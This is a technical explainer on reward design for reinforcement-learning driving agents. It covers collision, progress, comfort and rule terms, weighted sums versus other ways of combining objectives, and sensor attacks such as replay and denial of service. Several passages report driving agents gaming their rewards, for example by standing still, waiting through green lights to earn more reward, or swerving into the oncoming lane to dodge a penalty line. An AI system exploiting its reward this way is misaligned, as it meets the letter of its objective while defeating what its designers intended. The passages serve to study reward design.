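# Combining safety and security in one reward for driving agents trained by reinforcement learning

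## Background: rewards, conflicting objectives and attacks on a driving agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers use this method to train programs that steer, brake and change lanes, mostly in simulated traffic. Driving is an awkward fit because the usual training methods maximise one number, while a good driver has several aims (no collisions, a reasonable journey time, a comfortable ride). The designer therefore has to decide how to combine these aims into one score.

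An attacker can block or forge the data that a car receives from its cameras, laser scanners and radio links, and a program that drives well on genuine data may drive badly when data is missing or false. Some researchers therefore add a term to the reward to score how the program behaves under attack. This work is at an early stage. *Safe and Secure Autonomy by Machine Learning Techniques* (Hassani, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) reviewed 129 articles from 2018 to 2024 and still listed standard benchmarks and robustness against adversaries among the gaps.

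### One car and its reward

*Resilience Analysis of Deep Q-Learning Algorithms in Driving Simulations Against Cyberattacks* (Aikins, Jagtap and Gao, 2022) describes a car trained in CARLA, a free driving simulator. The program imitates roads, vehicles and sensors, so the learner can crash without hurting anyone. Training ran for 100,000 attempts.

The *agent* is the program that drives. At each step it receives an *observation*, which here consisted of images of the road ahead, coloured by type of object, and scans from a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The observation may show only part of the *state*, the true situation on the road. The agent then picks an *action*. This agent had six: full braking, or 60% throttle with one of five steering settings. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes that rule. An *episode* is one attempt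 at driving, which here ended at the first collision or after 500 simulation steps (about 25 seconds).

After each action, the simulator returns a *reward*. Aikins and colleagues built their reward from six components, called *reward terms*, each of which scores one objective. The terms include a penalty of 200 for a collision and much smaller scores for speed, steering and distance to obstacles.

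Training does not aim at the reward of the next step alone. It aims at the highest expected *discounted return*:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The car in CARLA made a decision every 0.15 seconds, so a crash 20 decisions later is three seconds away. A penalty of 200 at that distance counts as 164 if γ is 0.99 and as 24 if γ is 0.9. Because the agent is rewarded for speed immediately and penalized for collisions later, the discount factor acts rather like a weight on safety, even before any explicit weight is chosen.

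Aikins and colleagues used DQN (deep Q-network), in which a neural network estimates the return from each action on a fixed list and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic) dominate recent driving studies. Both methods adjust the policy directly, with help from a network that estimates returns, so they can also set continuous quantities such as a steering angle.

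### Speed against distance

Consider a car that follows another on a busy road. A longer gap leaves more time to brake, but at any given distance it also means driving more slowly. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) gives a simple rule for the link. Below the free-flow speed, the desired speed is

(distance to the vehicle ahead − standstill distance) ÷ desired time gap

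The time gap is how many seconds of travel separate the two vehicles. With 45 metres to the vehicle ahead and a standstill distance of 5 metres, a two-second gap allows a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a three-second gap only 13 (48 km/h). Both gaps are realistic, since *Adaptive Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Considering Human Behavioral Diversity* (2022) lists recommendations from 1.8 seconds in Germany to 3 seconds on rural roads in Sweden.

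A single reward hides this conflict by combining the objectives into one number. The alternative is a *reward vector*, which has one number per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) formulates the problem as a multi-objective Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states, actions, probabilities with which actions change the state, and a discount factor, but its reward is a vector, so the return of a policy is a vector too.

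Here are three policies for the same road, with invented figures. The speed score is the average speed divided by 30 metres per second, and the gap score is the average time gap divided by three seconds.

| Policy | Average speed | Average time gap | Speed score | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 27 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Roomy | 24 m/s | 2.4 s | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jerky | 21 m/s | 1.8 s | 0.7 | 0.6 |

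The jerky policy brakes late and picks up speed slowly, so it does worse than the roomy policy on both objectives. The roomy policy is therefore the better choice however people weigh speed against distance. The close and roomy policies are each better than the other on one objective. Both are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy beats them on one objective without doing worse on another. The set of all such policies is the *Pareto front*. Hayes and colleagues note that vectors give only a partial ordering of policies, and that choosing within the front requires extra information about which objectives matter more.

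*Scalarisation*, which is any rule that turns several reward terms into one number, supplies that information. The usual rule is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results. With equal weights of 0.5, the roomy policy scores 0.80 and the close one 0.65. With weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on the gap, the close policy scores 0.85 and the roomy one 0.80. The close policy scores higher whenever the speed weight is above 0.8. The ranking changes only because the designer values speed differently, since each policy drives the same way under both sets of weights. Some preferences cannot be expressed by any set of weights.

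In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained an agent to drive a truck on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent could set a time gap of one, two or three seconds, change its desired speed by one metre per second, or change lane. The three entries of its reward vector, all measured in money, were the driver's pay, the energy cost, and a term combining the revenue from arriving with the cost of a collision. The researchers ran the trained agent under 500 different weightings of these entries and found a clear trade-off between driver cost and energy cost, with and without other traffic.

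They kept only policies without collisions, because a truck that crashes early has low wage and energy costs and would look cheap. That was sensible, but each policy was tested for only five episodes. A policy that crashes in one episode out of ten would complete five without a collision 59% of the time, so a policy's place on the plotted front is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Ice and adversaries

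The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recounts. Read literally, that could cover an attack by a hacker as well as a burst tyre. Reward design needs a narrower sense, so here *safety* concerns harm from ordinary hazards such as ice or another driver's mistake, and *security* concerns harm that an adversary causes on purpose. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* instead counts malicious use under safety.

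Moradi, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework for Security Enhancement in Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate the difference between safety and security with a car doing 65 mph in light rain. When the car hits black ice, it should ease off the throttle and make precise steering corrections. Moments later, an attacker sends forged messages over the car's internal network and locks the steering. Steering corrections no longer work, so the car has to detect the attack and fall back on something the attacker does not control.

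The right response to an attack can be the wrong response to a road hazard. A *mitigation action* is a response to a suspected attack. One of the actions Moradi and colleagues give their agent is to drive on the last valid sensor data instead of the current data. This makes sense for a moment if someone is jamming the camera, but on ice it could be a bad mistake, since the fresh readings may be the only sign that the road has changed. Their other mitigation action, slowing down, can help in both cases if the car does it gently. A reward simply for slowing down therefore cannot show whether the agent has learned anything about attacks.

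Unlike ice, an attacker can also adapt to the driver. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with an example from computer networks. A sender attaches a short check value, computed from the message, so that the receiver can spot accidental changes. An adversary who alters the message can compute a new check value to match, so the receiver doesn't notice the change. Similarly, a policy that copes with random sensor noise may still fail against noise that an attacker chooses.

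### What an attacker changes

In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) list the points where attackers can interfere: the car's surroundings, its observations, the actions on their way to the actuators and, during training, the reward. They also warn that the evidence on driving comes largely from simulators. Denial of service, false data and observation perturbations all act through the observations of a trained agent.

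*Denial of service* makes sensor data go missing or arrive late, for instance by flooding the car's internal network with messages. When Aikins and colleagues cut off all sensor data to their car, it mostly braked. When they interrupted the data half the time, it crawled and often finished the episode without a crash. They interpret this as built-in resilience, but that seems too favourable, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is also a hazard. Cutting the LiDAR alone changed almost nothing, while cutting the camera images alone made the car crawl again. The agent had barely learned to use the LiDAR, so the LiDAR provided little backup for the camera.

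*False data* arrive on time and look normal but are wrong. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records genuine readings and feeds them back later. Under replay, the same car followed the recording instead of braking. It turned left when the old images showed a left turn, and it mostly went straight because most of the recording showed straight road. When only the camera images were false, most of its collisions were head-on. An agent that reacts cautiously to missing data can therefore still crash because of false data, and good results against denial of service are little evidence that it can handle deception.

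An attacker can also use false data to directly target the trade-off between speed and distance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who feeds in faulty readings to distort the spacing between vehicles, which raises the risk of accidents or reduces the flow of traffic. For example, suppose the reward has taught an agent to keep a two-second gap plus a standstill distance of 5 metres. If the true distance is 25 metres and the attacker reports 45, the agent's desired speed doubles from 10 to 20 metres per second.

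An *observation perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to what the agent senses. Its size is bounded by ε, which makes it harder to detect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the standard description, in which the adversary alters the observation but not the true state. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. They also built a toy problem with three states. The policy that is best in *clean conditions*, with no attack, earns no reward once an adversary can swap one state's observation for another's, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

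Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, add a limit on how often the attacker may act. Their agent receives 26 numbers about its own motion and that of its neighbours, and sets the car's acceleration. In slightly simplified notation, what it receives at step t is

õₜ = oₜ + xₜδₜ

where oₜ is the true observation, δₜ is the perturbation, and xₜ is 1 if the attacker acts at that step and 0 otherwise. The sum of all the xₜ in an episode may not exceed the *attack budget*, the number of time steps at which the attacker may act. A small budget does not make the attacker harmless, because Wei and colleagues train theirs to save its moves for the moments when an error is most likely to end in a collision.

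### Why the agent needs a belief

A driving agent cannot directly observe whether it is under attack. A frozen camera image may come from a jammed network or a loose cable, and a replayed image looks like any other. The usual model for this problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent estimates how likely each hidden state is from incomplete observations and chooses its actions accordingly. *Dynamic Security Resource Allocation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* applies this model to a car that must decide how much of its limited energy to use on monitoring for attacks with an imperfect detector.

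The agent's *belief* is its current probability that an attack is under way. In the design of Moradi and colleagues, this belief is based on message timing and on heartbeat signals, the regular pulses that show a component is still working. Their simulated detector is right 90% of the time. A car that reacted to every alarm would often react to false ones, so the agent instead receives a belief that builds up over successive readings, alongside the camera image and its own speed. The agent is not told whether an attack is actually under way, but the simulator has this information during training, so the reward for each response can depend on it.

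The accuracy of the agent's belief that it is under attack depends on the observation probabilities used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed observation probabilities cannot describe a worst-case adversary, who picks whatever the policy handles worst. If the detector relies on message timing, an attacker can replay old images at the expected rate, and the belief stays low while the car responds to the recording.

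## Writing the terms for collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules

The *driving reward* is the part of the reward that scores ordinary driving. Designers add any reward for responding to attacks on top of it, so a flaw in the driving reward affects the car whether or not anyone attacks it. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found no industry standard that a reward designer could use for any of the four. The prevailing comfort standard, for instance, measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine. Each research team therefore writes its own formulas, so two papers' comfort terms may measure different things.

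*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers on agents in CARLA. Its table lists 72 papers whose reward includes a collision penalty, 59 with a speed term, 38 with a penalty for drifting from the lane centre or planned path, and 21 with a steering penalty. Only seven penalise traffic violations such as running a red light. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) had already found that collision and speed were the most common terms for safety and efficiency.

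### Collisions and near misses

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty:

r = −x if the car hits something, and 0 otherwise

A dozen of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed give every collision the same penalty, x. The agent therefore loses as much reward for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The value of x also means little by itself, because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms.

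A designer can instead set a different penalty for each kind of accident. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. This gives pedestrians extra protection, but if a car can avoid a stopped vehicle only by steering onto an empty verge, it gets a smaller penalty for hitting the vehicle.

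The penalty can also grow with the car's speed v at the moment of impact. One version in the 2024 review is

r = −x(v² + 0.5)

The penalty is 25.5x for a crash at 5 metres per second and 100.5x for one at 10, so it roughly follows the energy of the impact. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a milder version, −C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the impact speed. Its agents learn by driving among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Doubling the impact speed from 5 to 10 metres per second raises this penalty by only a third, so an agent that can no longer avoid a crash gains less by braking than it would under the first penalty.

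Both formulas use the speed of the agent's own car, so an agent that stops in a motorway lane and is hit from behind receives the smallest possible penalty. This matters for attacks because the agent that Aikins and colleagues tested mostly braked when it lost its sensor data.

Collision penalties treat a near miss like perfectly safe driving. *Time-to-collision* fills this gap. It is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it, so a car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left. A common penalty is

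r = −1 ÷ (time-to-collision) if that time is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The penalty is 0.5 at two seconds and 1 at one second. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test. It projects every road user one second ahead at constant speed and halves the agent's reward for progress if the agent's car would overlap with anything. In CARLA, the reduction from a single near miss lasts for 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds of driving at the paper's training rate.

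Time-to-collision does not capture the risk of following too closely at a constant distance. A car one metre behind another at the same speed gets no penalty because it is not closing the gap, although it could not stop in time if the car ahead braked. A penalty on short time gaps would cover this case. Abouelazm and colleagues still consider time-to-collision the better measure of risk, since a short gap is not always critical. They recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous risk term, which may use either measure.

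### Progress

A reward for reaching the destination measures what the passenger wants, but it comes only at the end of the trip, so an agent that never arrives learns nothing from it. Designers therefore often reward the distance covered at each step. If the formula ignores direction, the agent can earn this reward by driving away from its goal. Using straight-line distance to the goal is only slightly better because roads bend, so the 2024 review recommends using distance along the route.

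*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) measures progress along the route, counts backward movement as zero and caps the reward at the distance the speed limit allows. Because this term does not penalize reversing, a car could in principle back up and be rewarded again for covering the same stretch. The agent is scored over only 3.2 seconds at a time, so it has little time to do this.

Speed is a common stand-in for distance. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses speed divided by a maximum of 80 km/h. This term always pays more for going faster, so other terms have to hold the car back. The alternative is a target speed. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses

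r = −(v − 15)²

with v in metres per second. A car that slows to 10 in heavy rain loses 25 at every step, even if 10 is the right speed. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most targets are fixed in this way, usually at the speed limit.

A target can also change with the road ahead. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt the reward of Think2Drive, an earlier driving agent, in which the target is 80% of the speed limit on an open road. It falls as the car approaches a red light, a stop sign or another vehicle, and reaches zero 8 metres from the vehicle. The speed term is then

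r = 1 − |v − target| ÷ 7.5

This no longer penalises the car for slowing down behind traffic, but the agent now learns to match a hand-written rule for choosing speeds, including any mistakes in it.

The last common form is a small penalty for every step. In *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Li and Chan (2019) subtract 0.05 times the length of the step. The penalty encourages the car to finish quickly, but if it is too large, crashing can yield a higher total reward than waiting.

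### Comfort

Comfort terms usually penalise acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or steering. A driver who takes one second to reach a deceleration of 3 m/s² causes a jerk of 3 m/s³, and a driver who takes a tenth of a second causes 30 m/s³. An acceleration penalty scores the two drivers about the same, though passengers would notice the difference. Even so, only four of the papers in the table by Delavari and colleagues penalise jerk.

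Researchers disagree widely about what counts as uncomfortable. Sisask and colleagues penalise every step with an acceleration above 3 m/s² in any direction. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues allow braking of up to 4.05 m/s², a limit taken from human driving. In CARLA they allow up to 20 m/s², which is harder than ordinary cars can brake on a dry road. They explain that they had no human reference for CARLA's vehicle physics, so they chose loose limits that the agent could meet.

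Each comfort term can also penalise good driving. A penalty on large steering angles lowers the reward at every sharp corner, and a penalty on hard braking discourages emergency stops. Abouelazm and colleagues found two papers with a hard-braking penalty and nine with no comfort term.

### Traffic rules

Most rule terms concern lanes and speed limits. A typical lane term is the negative of the distance from the lane centre divided by the lane width. Speed-limit terms usually grow with the excess speed. In Jaeger and colleagues' reward, the reward for progress falls steadily to zero as the agent's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. None of the papers in the 2024 review enforces the limit strictly or has a way to relax a rule, for example to let a car cross a line to avoid an obstacle.

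That flexibility matters because the safest path is sometimes off-centre. Jaeger and colleagues had to allow half a metre of drift in nuPlan, partly because of roadside parked cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

A rule term can also measure the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues penalised their agent for crossing a line on the road while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the agent sometimes avoided it by swinging into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently.

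The reward had no term for stop signs because the map does not distinguish them from yield signs. In 117 recorded violations, the agent often ignored the sign when it had nobody to give way to. It stopped for approaching vehicles in many cases, presumably because of the collision penalty. But in 14% of the violations, it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation. An agent can therefore learn some of the purpose behind a rule from a collision penalty, but not reliably.

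### Why not include everything?

The right terms depend on the task. In the survey by Li and colleagues, rewards for car following focus on speed and distance, while rewards for merging usually include a bonus for reaching the target lane. Parking rewards score the car's final position and heading, and racing rewards mostly score progress and lap time. City driving needs the widest mix of terms, including terms for route completion and traffic rules.

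Li and colleagues advise against adding terms beyond what the task needs, because they make tuning harder and can send conflicting signals. Their example is a reward for staying near the lane centre, which helps an agent learn to stay on the road but, combined with safety terms, can make the car follow slow traffic indefinitely.

*Reward shaping* encourages behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of measuring the outcome. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. Shaping can speed up learning but lower the quality of the best policy the agent can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning.

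An experiment by Jaeger and colleagues shows both effects. They compared their own reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent. Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. Theirs gives credit only for route completion, reduces that credit for lesser faults and ends the episode after serious ones. Agents received a driving score out of 100, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. With 256 samples per training update, the agent trained on Roach's reward scored 34 and the agent trained on theirs scored 21. With 1,024 samples, the first agent's score fell to 2 and the second's rose to 38. The agent trained on Roach's reward had learned to stand still on many routes, since it still received high rewards for position and orientation.

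This is strong evidence that a popular summed reward can fail badly, but weaker evidence against extra terms in general, because the two rewards also combine their terms differently. In nuPlan, the same researchers improved their score by about 2.5 points when they added separate terms for time-to-collision, comfort and speed. *Driving is a Game* (2025), on a planner that also predicts other drivers' responses, reports that removing terms noticeably lowered performance, with progress mattering most. Changing the weights had only a minor effect. A term is therefore worth keeping if it measures something the task needs, and its effect on training has to be tested.

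### Hidden weights

A collision penalty is large and rare. It measures a real outcome, but the agent has to crash to learn from it. A speed reward is small and arrives at every step, so it guides the agent constantly. However, it accumulates, and an agent can find ways to collect it without driving well. Jaeger and colleagues saw this with Roach's reward, which the agent receives for standing still at a red light because the correct speed there is zero. Some agents learned to wait through the short green phase to collect more of this reward at the next red.

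How often a reward term applies acts as a weight on it, even if the designer never set one. In the tests by Sisask and colleagues, the reward subtracts 0.01 for each step of harsh acceleration and 2 for a crash at 10 metres per second. At ten steps per second, 20 seconds of harsh acceleration add up to the same penalty as the crash.

The choice of units has the same effect. With the target-speed formula above, a car travelling at 10 metres per second when the target is 15 loses 25 points. If the designer enters the same speeds in km/h, the car loses 324 points, which gives the term about 13 times as much weight relative to the other terms.

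For this reason, published weights can be misleading. For lane changes, Wang and colleagues give the car's turning rate a weight of 2 and its distance from the target lane's centre a weight of 0.05, which is 40 times smaller. Yet when the car is 3.5 metres from the centre and turning gently at 0.05 radians per second, the distance penalty is 0.175 and the turning penalty is 0.1.

Here is an invented ten-second drive, scored every 0.1 seconds. The speed limit is 45 km/h, so the target speed is 10 m/s. The car holds that speed for nine seconds, 0.4 metres off its planned line. A vehicle then pulls out 8 metres ahead, and the target speed drops to zero. The car brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the vehicle one second later at 6 m/s. The comfort rule is the threshold that Sisask and colleagues use, and the other rules come from Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt version of the Think2Drive reward. The example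 leaves out all weights, and the collision penalty replaces the other terms in the final step.

| Term | Score | Total over the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − (difference from target ÷ 7.5), each step | +89.4 |
| Distance | metres travelled, each step | +97.4 |
| Lane position | −(metres off the line ÷ 8), each step | −5.0 |
| Comfort | −1 for each step above 3 m/s² | −9.0 |
| Collision | −1 − impact speed, once | −7.0 |

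The drive ends in a crash and still scores 165.8, because the speed and distance terms together add 187 points, almost 27 times the collision penalty. These two terms also largely reward the same thing, a redundancy that Knox and colleagues tell designers to look for.

The crash even loses the car fewer points than the uncomfortable braking before it. Without braking, the car would have hit the vehicle at 10 metres per second and scored 168.8, three points more than with braking. Sisask and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying their comfort term by at most 0.01, which would cut the total comfort penalty here from 9 to 0.09 or less.

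The main deterrent against crashing is the future reward lost when a crash ends the episode, which is not listed in the table. Each further second at the target speed would have earned about 20 points, so a crash ten seconds before the end of the route loses about 200 points, far more than the written penalty of 7. This deterrent shrinks as the car nears its destination, although a crash there is just as harmful.

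These totals also depend on the step length. If the simulator scored the same drive every 0.05 seconds, the speed, lane and comfort totals would roughly double, while the distance and collision totals would barely change. Knox and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the step length along with the reward.

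## Adding the terms up: what a weighted sum can and cannot express

A weighted sum turns the reward terms into one number at every step:

R = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + …

The weights determine how much of one term offsets a given amount of another. When Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt the Think2Drive reward, they used weights of 1 for speed, 1 for distance travelled, 2 for position and 0.5 for steering. The position term subtracts an eighth of a point for each metre off the planned line. With a weight of 2, being one metre off the line for one step subtracts a quarter of a point, which cancels the distance reward for 25 centimetres of travel. Only the ratios between weights affect how policies rank, since doubling every weight doubles every policy's score.

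Abouelazm and colleagues review thirteen papers that add the terms without weights and nine that use hand-tuned weights. They object that a plain sum treats all objectives as equally important. In practice it rarely does, because each term's units and how often it applies already act as weights.

A weighted sum is easiest to defend when every term converts into money. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the prices per kilo. The truck agent that Pathare and colleagues trained is similar, since its wages, energy and collisions all cost money. Comfort and the risk of injury have no market price, so the designer has to choose their weights.

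### Why the usual algorithms work with a sum

The return is itself a sum of rewards over time, so it makes no difference whether the designer weights the terms at each step or weights their totals at the end. Suppose a drive has two steps, with safety rewards of 1 and 3 and progress rewards of 4 and 2, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Step by step, the weighted rewards are 1.9 and 2.7, which add up to 4.6. The totals are 4 for safety and 6 for progress, and weighting those also gives 4.6. In general,

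w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …]

Here rₜ is the vector of all the terms at step t, w is the vector of weights, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The left side applies the weights to a policy's average outcome, while the right side is the ordinary return of a single reward.

This equality lets a designer use DQN, PPO or SAC unchanged. These methods rely on the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of a situation is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Rewards from earlier in the drive can be ignored because they add the same amount to every option. Roijers and colleagues also point out that, under a weighted sum, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state. If the agent can observe the state, it therefore needs neither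 a memory of past rewards nor random choices.

Adding the terms up hides the reasons for a decision. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot knocked over a vase. An agent with a single value estimate could report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With a separate estimate for each objective, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. A designer can keep this information by estimating the return of each term separately and applying the weights afterwards.

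### A compromise that no weights choose

Here are three invented policies, scored from 0 to 1 on safety and progress. Each of the last three columns shows their weighted sums for a different weight on safety, with the rest of the weight on progress.

| Policy | Safety | Progress | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
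| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

B is Pareto-optimal, since A makes less progress and C is less safe, and many people would choose it. Yet B never has the highest score in the table, and no other weights would change that. With a safety weight of w, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and beats B whenever w is above 3/7 (about 0.43). C scores 0.9 − 0.7w and beats B whenever w is below 4/7 (about 0.57). Together these ranges cover every possible weight, so at least one of A and C always beats B.

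As a designer slowly raises the safety weight, the best policy therefore remains C up to a weight of 0.5 and then jumps to A. The car never adopts a moderate style of driving because no weight makes one optimal, so this result does not show that the car cannot learn one.

On a graph of safety against progress, B lies in a dent, below the straight line from A to C. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) drew attention to such limits and supplied three test problems with known fronts. According to the summary in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), a method that uses only linear weights cannot find policies in the dents. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) confirmed this in small discrete environments, where even 11 sets of weights left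 gaps in the front.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no ordinary reward, meaning one that gives one number for each state and action, can do better than a weighted sum if it has to rank all policies correctly. If any such reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives gives that order too.

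The theorem still allows a reward that makes B the best policy, since such a reward exists for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. For example, the reward could be 1 whenever the car does what B would do, but the designer would have to know B already. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment.

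### Alternating between A and C

B is Pareto-optimal only if A and C can't be mixed. A car that alternates between A and C from drive to drive, or picks one by coin toss before each drive, averages 0.55 on both objectives, which beats B on both. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof of the general result. If a policy may choose its actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, the set of achievable averages is convex, and each Pareto-optimal point can be recovered with some choice of weights.

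The proof is correct but less helpful than it seems, because at equal weights A, C and every mixture of them score exactly 0.55, so the reward does not favor the even mixture. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways to reach the points between A and C: mixing policies deliberately, or adding reward terms that level off as an objective improves.

A good average may also be the wrong goal. Suppose the safety score is the time gap divided by three seconds, as in the earlier car-following example. A then keeps a gap of 2.7 seconds, B 1.5 seconds and C 0.6 seconds. Alternating A and C gives an average gap of 1.65 seconds, slightly better than B. But if every drive must keep a gap of at least one second, B always meets the requirement, while the mixture fails on the half of its drives that use C, however large the gap is on the others.

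Other fields have the same problem. Hayes and colleagues reject a random policy for a dam if it could drain the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes are. Roijers and colleagues consider it inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by coin toss. With a driving agent, an attacker who can tell which policy the car is following could also wait for a drive with short gaps, and the average of 0.55 would then no longer describe the drives that are attacked.

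### What to average, and when

The choice between B and the mixture depends on whether scalarisation happens before or after averaging over drives. Suppose the rule takes the lower of the two scores. If each score is first averaged over many drives, the mixture gets 0.55 and B gets 0.50, so the mixture is preferred. If the rule is instead applied to each drive before averaging, A and C both get 0.2, so the mixture also averages 0.2 and B is preferred.

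A designer can also apply the rule at every step. The next table adds a car that follows A for the first half of each drive and C for the second half. It ignores discounting and assumes that each policy earns its scores at a constant rate.

| Where the rule applies | B throughout | A and C on alternate drives | A and C within each drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all drives | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
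| Each drive | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Each step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With an equally weighted sum, every row would read 0.50, 0.55, 0.55. This is the equality from the start of this section. In the terms of *AETDICE* (2026), only a linear rule commutes with the expectation, meaning that it gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging.

Researchers call the first row's approach *scalarised expected returns* and the second row's *expected scalarised returns*. Hayes and colleagues explain the difference using the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Similarly, a company that runs a fleet of cars may care about averages, while a passenger cares about one trip.

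Mertens and colleagues use a car hitting something as their example of a single-step effect. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash, and the harm must be calculated for each impact before anything is added. They argue that one problem can contain effects on several timescales at once, and that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. A toxic substance, for example, can harm a worker through a single high dose, a month's total or years of low exposure. Driving seems similar, with injuries from single impacts, discomfort that builds up over a trip, and accident rates that can only be measured across a whole fleet.

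Learning is also harder when a non-linear rule is applied to a whole drive. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the agent is scored by the lower of its two totals and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, the first option is better, because it leads to (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better, because it leads to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). The best action depends on what the agent has already collected, so the Bellman equation no longer works unless the state includes the running totals. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example where outcomes depend on chance and an agent that chooses actions by a non-linear rule ends up with a policy that is not even Pareto-optimal, meaning that another policy does better on average on at least one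 objective and no worse on any.

A rule applied at each step avoids this difficulty. It produces one reward per step, and standard algorithms can maximise the sum of these rewards. However, the designer no longer controls the balance over a whole drive.

### Switching rules and worst terms

Five papers in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues switch between rewards according to the situation. For instance, a rule might count only safety when the time-to-collision is below two seconds and only progress otherwise, so that progress cannot make up for danger in an emergency. The review finds that switching works in simple scenarios but needs a lot of expert knowledge, and that the list of conditions grows quickly in realistic traffic.

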